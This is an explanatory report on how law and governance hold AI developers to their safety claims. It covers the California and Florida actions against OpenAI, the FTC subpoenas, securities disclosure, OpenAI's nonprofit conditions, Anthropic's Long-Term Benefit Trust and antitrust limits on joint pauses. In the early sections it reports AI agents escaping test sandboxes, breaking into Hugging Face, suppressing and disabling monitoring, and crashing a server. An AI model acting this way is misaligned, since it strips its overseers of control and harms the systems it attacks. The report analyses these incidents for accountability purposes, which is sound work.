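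On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards, keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. Altman had recently supported calls to slow AI development, and the state argued that OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". That argument doesn't quite follow, because a developer can consistently want a rule that slows everyone and oppose an order that stops only itself. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

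### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", computing environments meant to keep a model from reaching other systems.

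California alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and violated its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days after it began. OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, so the main dispute is over what it knew beforehand and what it had promised.

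A claim about monitoring is easier to test than a claim about a mission, because logs should record which agents OpenAI monitored, what alerts they triggered and how staff responded. California also objects that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, but this is weaker evidence of deception because evaluators often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The test environment then has to contain the model, so it matters more whether OpenAI had good reason to call that environment secure.

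OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. That other laboratories have identified the same problem may bear on whether the state is treating companies fairly, but it doesn't make OpenAI's assurances true. His point about safeguards and reports is stronger, although reports published after July can't substantiate claims made earlier.

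Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Using such reports as evidence could discourage developers from publishing them. Courts can reduce this risk by focusing on the gap between what a company knew and what it said, because companies narrow that gap when they disclose problems.

California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company has cooperated. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. A judge can settle this by ordering OpenAI to produce particular documents.

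California is seeking orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Penalties would be $400,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Large counts are possible, since in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

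California's Unfair Competition Law covers deception about more than catastrophic risk, while SB 53's ban on false statements is largely limited to it. The state's public nuisance claim doesn't depend on deception, so California could lose its argument about OpenAI's assurances and still obtain an order about testing. The case was only weeks old in early December, and the allegations remain unproven.

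### The FTC's inquiry

Other officials are still gathering evidence. In August, Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

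Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the agency has found that a company broke the law.

The FTC can compare a public safety claim with the test results, emails and budgets behind it, and question the people who approved it. This is close to the access a reviewer would need to establish a developer's real reason for a decision. But the FTC normally keeps such material confidential during an investigation, and may close the case without explaining what it found. The claim must also have a connection to consumers, as an advertisement that says a model is safe clearly does. A company's explanation for withholding a model from sale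 may not, unless the company also used that explanation to promote its other products.

### Claims to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public is also accountable to investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering on record.

Before offering shares to the public, a company files a registration statement describing its business and its main risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document contained a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares may also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a financial reason to check a developer's safety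 claims before the sale. For later statements, investors usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

Even a stated opinion can mislead investors, who may expect it to have a fair basis, the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). If a developer's registration statement said "we believe the risk of catastrophe is very low" but omitted that an outside reviewer had found the evidence inadequate, the omission could make the statement misleading even if the opinion were sincere and correct. METR made such a finding about part of an Anthropic risk report in May.

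Warnings have a similar weakness if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning. A developer that warned only that its agents "could" escape a test environment would take a similar legal risk if some had already done so.

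Anthropic reduced that risk by publishing *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October, six weeks before the offering, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Investors who bought shares in November would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden this. Anthropic also warned that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios. That warning concerns harm to the company, which is what securities law mainly requires companies to disclose. Harm to the public matters to investors only as far as it affects their shares' value.

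The possible damages are much larger than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because of a misleading statement in its registration statement, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if every share in the offering qualified. But on 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune, so buyers who still held them had no loss to recover. Investors also do not necessarily want caution. Securities law would not stop a company from releasing dangerous models to keep up with its rivals if it truthfully told investors that it would do so.

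### Claims to legislators

Developers make most of their competitiveness claims to governments, and the law protects such claims far more than claims made elsewhere. In the leading case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), American railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, disguising some of their material as the work of independent groups. The US Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate competition law, even though it was deceptive. Courts have since applied the same protection against many other kinds of legal claim, because it rests largely on the constitutional right to petition the government.

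There is good reason for this protection, because small campaign groups might be the first to fall silent if a company could sue everyone who exaggerated while asking for a law. Legislators can also question a lobbyist or hear from opponents, whereas a customer usually has only the advertisement. But legislators have to do this themselves, because a court is unlikely to check the claim for them.

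Suppose a developer says, "A state testing law would delay our models by six months and hand the AI lead to China." Where the developer makes this statement determines how far legal action can test it.

| Where the developer makes the claim | How the law could test it |
|---|---|
| A lobbying letter to state legislators | Hardly at all, even if the figure is wrong |
| A written submission to a federal agency | Prosecutors could act if someone knowingly lied about a material fact |
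| Sworn testimony to Congress | Perjury, if the witness knowingly lied about a material fact |
| A registration statement for a share offering | Investors could sue if the six-month figure was misleading and mattered to the value of the shares |
| An advertisement | The FTC could ask for evidence, but only if the claim would affect customers' choices |

The six-month delay is the easiest part to test, since the company's own schedules could contradict it. "Hand the AI lead to China" is a prediction, and it is very difficult to prove that someone knowingly lied about a prediction. The same applies to OpenAI's warning to the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies could not rely on fair use.

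The protection also weakens when a company deceives an agency about facts that only the company knows. The FTC accused the oil company Unocal of telling California regulators that its research on cleaner petrol was free to use, while it was seeking patents on the results. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patents, which let Unocal charge other refiners. Unocal settled in 2005 by agreeing not to enforce the patents. A developer that made up compliance costs to influence an agency's testing rule might face a similar case, but probably not if it gave the same figures to a legislature.

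Public campaigns are harder to classify because customers see them too. When critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, the company defended itself in press releases and letters to university officials. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, partly because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. By the same reasoning, California could probably test a developer's public claim that it monitors every agent, even if the developer made it while opposing a law. The reasoning applies less clearly to a claim about China's progress, which is much further from the developer's own operations.

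Registration statements and other filings offer an indirect check on lobbying. If a developer tells legislators that a testing law would make it lose its lead, but tells investors that complying would have little effect on its business, legislators can ask it to explain the difference, even though the lobbying claim may still be protected.

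## Missions, charity law and benefit corporations

Consumer and securities laws mainly protect people who have bought something, such as a subscription or a share. But OpenAI and Anthropic say they exist to benefit humanity, and most people have bought nothing from either company. Whether anyone can hold a company to such a mission depends on its legal form. State attorneys general can intervene at OpenAI because a charity controls it. Anthropic has no controlling charity, so holding the company to its mission falls mainly to its shareholders and to a trust that the company designed.

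### OpenAI's argument that its mission required more capital

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI argued that this structure no longer suited the mission. It said the mission needed far more money than it had expected, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares. Its original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

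OpenAI plausibly needed a lot of money to stay at the frontier. In April 2025 investors led by SoftBank promised up to $40 billion, part of it conditional on a restructuring. But OpenAI's mission doesn't clearly require it to be at the frontier, because AGI could benefit humanity whoever builds it. OpenAI even promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

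The argument was weakest on the nonprofit's control of the company. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank completed its investment anyway. Raising the money therefore did not require ending the nonprofit's control, so the original plan would have failed the necessity stage of the proportionality test.

### The attorneys general's review

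Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its mission. A charity with millions of beneficiaries might otherwise spend its money fighting their lawsuits, so the law leaves enforcement mainly to the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California also supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

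Anyone else can only ask these officials to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses the group of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

Delaware's review took just over a year. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and could have gone to court to oppose the plan. An evaluator like METR has nothing comparable. But the two states announced conditions but no findings, so the public never learned whether they accepted that the mission required the capital. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also notes that Bonta's office is "solely relying" on information and promises from OpenAI.

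The main conditions, which took effect in October 2025, are:

- Safety decisions: on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Safety committee: a committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Committee chair: the chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
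- Control: only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- Notice: California gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.
- Reporting: the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

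The rule on safety decisions is unusually strict, but the argument about capital could weaken it. A director is barred from voting to release a risky model because it will raise the share price, but could argue that the release will bring in revenue for research the mission depends on. A reviewer would need the board's records to tell whether the director was following the mission. The agreement also doesn't define "safety and security issues".

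The notice rules cover changes to OpenAI's structure, not its models, so they do not require the company to warn either state before a dangerous release. When California gets notice, it can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but the agreement gives it no veto.

Neither side can end the California agreement alone, which will matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms because its structure was depressing its valuation. California also has an economic interest in accommodating OpenAI. The agreement cites the company's jobs and its contribution of over a billion dollars a year to the state's economy, and its first promise is to keep the headquarters in California. Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later over its safety claims.

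### What Musk v. Altman decided

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and now runs a rival developer. He tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself, in a $150 billion suit that accused it and Sam Altman of betraying the charitable purpose he had funded. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

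Musk lost, but the verdict did not establish that OpenAI serves its mission. It does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. The jury also could not have considered how OpenAI handled the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened two months after the verdict.

The trial did produce sworn testimony that OpenAI had not volunteered. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role, but his description leaves out its power to halt a release.

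### How OpenAI has kept the conditions

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). In September 2026 the coalition checked 20 commitments from the agreements against public evidence (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping 5 and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another 8. It listed the other 7 as doubtful, partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

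The coalition's main doubt concerns the safety rule. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test, but advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. These decisions look careless in hindsight, but that does not show that anyone put profit ahead of the mission. To establish that, a reviewer would need to know why staff let the tests continue and whether a launch date influenced them.

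Outsiders also don't know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier incidents, and the committee can't halt something it hasn't heard about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

The committee's independence is also limited. In September Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also a director of the company, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such member. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

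### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the restructured OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

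Anthropic's directors may therefore weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's rule, as written, is stricter because its directors must ignore profit when they decide safety issues.

Delaware law also requires the company to send shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it, unless its charter or bylaws require this. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a public report every year, but the report does not have to explain particular decisions.

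Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Listing made it far easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. At the company's value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, 2% would have been worth about $35 billion. At the price on 4 December, shareholders needed only about 16,600 shares between them to reach $2 million.

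A member of the public who owns no shares can't sue the directors for striking the balance badly. Suppose Anthropic released a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital could try to sue for negligence, as it could with any company. But it could not argue that the directors had given too little weight to the public benefit, because under Delaware law they owe outsiders no duty based on that benefit.

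Shareholders who do sue will probably lose. Directors satisfy the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A court therefore won't ask whether they struck the best balance or whether a less harmful option was available.

The rule's main practical effect is to protect directors who give up profit for safety. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and lost billions in sales, its directors could tell shareholders that the law requires them to consider the public. This protection is useful, but the rule does more to permit caution than to require it. The shareholders who can enforce the duty would usually lose money if directors were more cautious.

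### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the benefit corporation form alone gives the public so little power. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust as the company's main innovation on that form. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic calls it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

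The Trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Trustees may not have a financial interest in the company. In October 2026 four of the seats were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
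- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

The trustees are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could make up for this by consulting experts. They can require an outside review of any risk report, though they did not require one for the August report. The power to require a review comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can revise more easily than its charter.

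The Trust's majority on the board can be fragile too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, points out that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, but for at least four months the Trust's appointees could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two directors chosen by shareholders. The Trust could have filled the seat at any time.

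Outsiders had trouble checking even these basic facts. The agreement governing the Trust was still unpublished in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. The analysis by loops suggests that the Trust would do this mostly through the directors it elects. Anthropic must notify the Trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give those directors time to object.

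### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the Trust's four board seats in place but gave the company's seven co-founders much more power over everything else. They jointly hold a new share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. Investors in the offering share the remaining 49.9% with the other ordinary shareholders. According to the filing, these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share lapses if the group holding it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

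The people who could override the Trust also changed. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could have terminated it, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as now letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them.

This reduces the risk that investors will abolish the Trust to increase their returns. But the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and its president, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. They also have a lot of money at stake. Each held about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

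It is still reasonable to have some way to override the Trust, because trustees who choose their own successors are unelected and could drift from the mission or make bad decisions. According to the paper on such arrangements that Fortune describes, Anthropic's is the better model, partly because investors could terminate the Trust. But it is hard to choose someone who could remove bad trustees and would not want to remove others for being inconvenient.

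### Information, independence, power and reasons

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Attorneys general | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The chair receives what the company's directors receive, plus safety information | Regular meetings with OpenAI, and notice of structural changes | Risk reports, and notice of certain major actions |
| Independence | In September only the chair was not also a director of the company | Elected officials, although California wants OpenAI's jobs and taxes | Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their successors |
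| Power to stop a decision | Can halt a release | Can go to court, but have no veto over releases | Elects four of seven directors, and must approve any risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role |
| Duty to publish reasons | None known | None under the agreements | None known |

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power to stop a release, while Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the business they oversee. The attorneys general are the most independent of both companies, but they learn about OpenAI's models largely from OpenAI. None of the three appears to have a duty to tell the public why it allowed a risky decision, so outsiders learn of their work mostly through lawsuits or leaks.

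### Whether these bodies restrain companies

The two attorneys general have the clearest record of restraining a developer, because they made OpenAI abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Kolter's testimony is also good evidence. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays are modest evidence against that claim. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted, or whether the company would have delayed those models anyway. An oversight body can also restrain a company without leaving a record, if executives drop a plan because they expect the body to object.

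OpenAI's history is one reason for scepticism. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal power it needed, but it lost because the staff could take the company's value with them by leaving, and many owned a share of that value. Employees could also help the founders overrule Anthropic's Trust, so its trustees might face similar pressure.

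The companies benefit from these bodies whether or not the bodies act. Anthropic describes the Trust on the cover of its prospectus, and OpenAI could not have restructured so smoothly without promising to keep its nonprofit in control. A body that approved everything could still give regulators, customers and employees the false sense of security that Anderljung and colleagues warn about.

Outsiders can learn less from the Trust's public record than from that of OpenAI's committee. The Trust has appointed directors and trustees, but it does not appear to have publicly opposed or delayed any decision by Anthropic. That could mean it has little influence, or that Anthropic has not yet done anything it would oppose. Both companies could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing a short annual list of the times these bodies objected to a decision, the general reason, and what the company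 did next. The list could omit technical details, and a year with no objections would also be informative.

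## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee can each slow down only one company. Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone may leave the public less safe. An agreement among developers to slow down together seems the obvious remedy, but it may be illegal even if it is justified on safety grounds, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less.

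Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a classic per se violation, and that a joint pause is in form an agreement not to develop or release products.

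A developer that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, because there is no agreement. The legal risk grows as developers make commitments to each other. Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer and others working on similar models pause their work. The scheme carries little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement might be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

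### Two defences that the US Supreme Court rejected

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and careless work, which would endanger the public.

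In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against the Society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether low bids made buildings less safe. The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason consider how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress had already decided that question, and only Congress could make exceptions. The Court called the Society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". But individual engineers could still refuse to bid, and the Court left room for professional rules that promote competition.

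In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), insurers wanted dentists to send X-rays with their claims so they could check whether treatment was necessary. The Federation forbade its members to send them. It defended the ban on quality-of-care grounds, arguing that X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis and that insurers relying on them might refuse to pay for treatment patients needed.

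The Court did not treat the dentists' rule as illegal per se, but it still upheld the FTC's decision against them. It compared their defence to the engineers' argument, because the dentists claimed that customers would make dangerous choices if given the information they wanted. The defence also failed on the facts, since insurers had their own dentists to review the X-rays and could ask for more information. The case therefore also matters for secrecy, because if several developers agreed to withhold test results that their customers wanted, they could not defend the agreement by arguing that customers would misunderstand the results.

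Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to developers because AI could cause a catastrophe that harms people who never bought anything from them. That distinction is weaker than it appears, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people might die.

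An American court could therefore reject a pause that would pass the proportionality test. It might accept that the danger was real and the pause necessary, but still rule that private companies may not make this choice together.

### A 90-day pause under European law

Companies have more scope to justify an agreement on safety grounds under European law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can show that it meets four conditions.

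In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission applied these rules and allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers' talks had begun as legitimate technical cooperation.

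Suppose three developers with 75% of European AI sales agree not to release a more capable model for 90 days. They plan to use the time to build a shared test for models that might escape control.

| Condition in Article 101(3) | Argument for the pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | The shared test would make later models safer | A delay is not progress in itself, so the developers need evidence that the test would work |
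| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Customers would be less likely to suffer an attack | Customers wait 90 days for better models, while much of the benefit goes to other people |
| The restrictions are indispensable | Each developer fears losing customers if it waits alone | If the test takes 30 days to build, the other 60 days need another reason |
| Competition survives for a substantial part of the products | The three still compete on price, and other companies have 25% of sales | If the other companies are far behind, nobody competes to release the best model |

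The second condition is a particular problem for AI safety. Suppose the developers have 100 million customers in a region of 450 million people, and a pause costs each customer €15, or €1.5 billion in total. The pause lowers the chance of a €100 billion cyberattack by two percentage points, which is worth €2 billion on average. Society as a whole therefore gains a net €500 million.

But under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, benefits outside the market count only if they reach customers within it. If the attack would harm everyone equally, the customers' share of the €2 billion is 100/450, or about €440 million, which is less than the €1.5 billion they lose, so the pause fails. If the attack would instead cause €400 billion in damage, their share is about €1.8 billion and the pause passes.

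In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers relying on Article 101(3) would have to support a figure like that with evidence and show how much a pause would reduce the risk.

### The proposals of July to September 2026

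Employees of the leading developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories mainly wanted the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). The letter did not commit any company to slow down.

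Amodei's September essay went further by proposing three steps:

- Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly supported the proposals the same day.

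Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

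The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Executives can publicly praise a proposal without promising each other anything, and the law protects requests for government action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work. The plaintiffs could present this as willingness to coordinate without permission, but Altman may have meant safety work that OpenAI could do alone.

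### The November plans and the problem of measurement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law instead of an agreement. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

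Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Competition law would hardly be an obstacle if legislation set these limits, but developers who set them by private agreement would be jointly capping the quality of their products.

Such limits also need a measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. For example, if a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

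Perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous. It might also deliberately make the model worse at predicting text while preserving its other abilities.

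The choice of measure also matters legally, because developers will find it hard to show that a limit is indispensable to safety if they can easily evade it.

### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen explain the term as rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. Sacks argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

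A fixed compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. Whether the charge holds therefore depends heavily on which companies the law would cover.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in an August post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and cited the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. He exaggerated slightly when he said such laws "completely exempt" companies below their thresholds, because SB 53 still places some duties on a lower-revenue company that trains a large enough model. But the law does not apply to most startups and businesses with custom models. If the federal law had similar thresholds, Sacks's objection about small models would mostly fail.

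The charge is stronger for open-weight models. Amodei also supports government testing of these models as they approach the frontier. An open-weight developer may have little revenue to pay for tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford them. But open-weight releases are permanent, so testing beforehand also matters most for these models. The government could reduce the conflict by paying for the tests.

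Whether Anthropic would gain from a slowdown depends on which developers it slows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of other developers when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed every developer equally would preserve that lead, while a rule that slowed only the development of the best models would help others catch up.

Amodei has described the effects of pacing in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In August he wrote that pacing only the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant in September that no frontier company would lose ground to another. But if the challengers that catch up include Chinese companies, the American lead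 shrinks. A reviewer should ask which effect the proposed law is designed to have.

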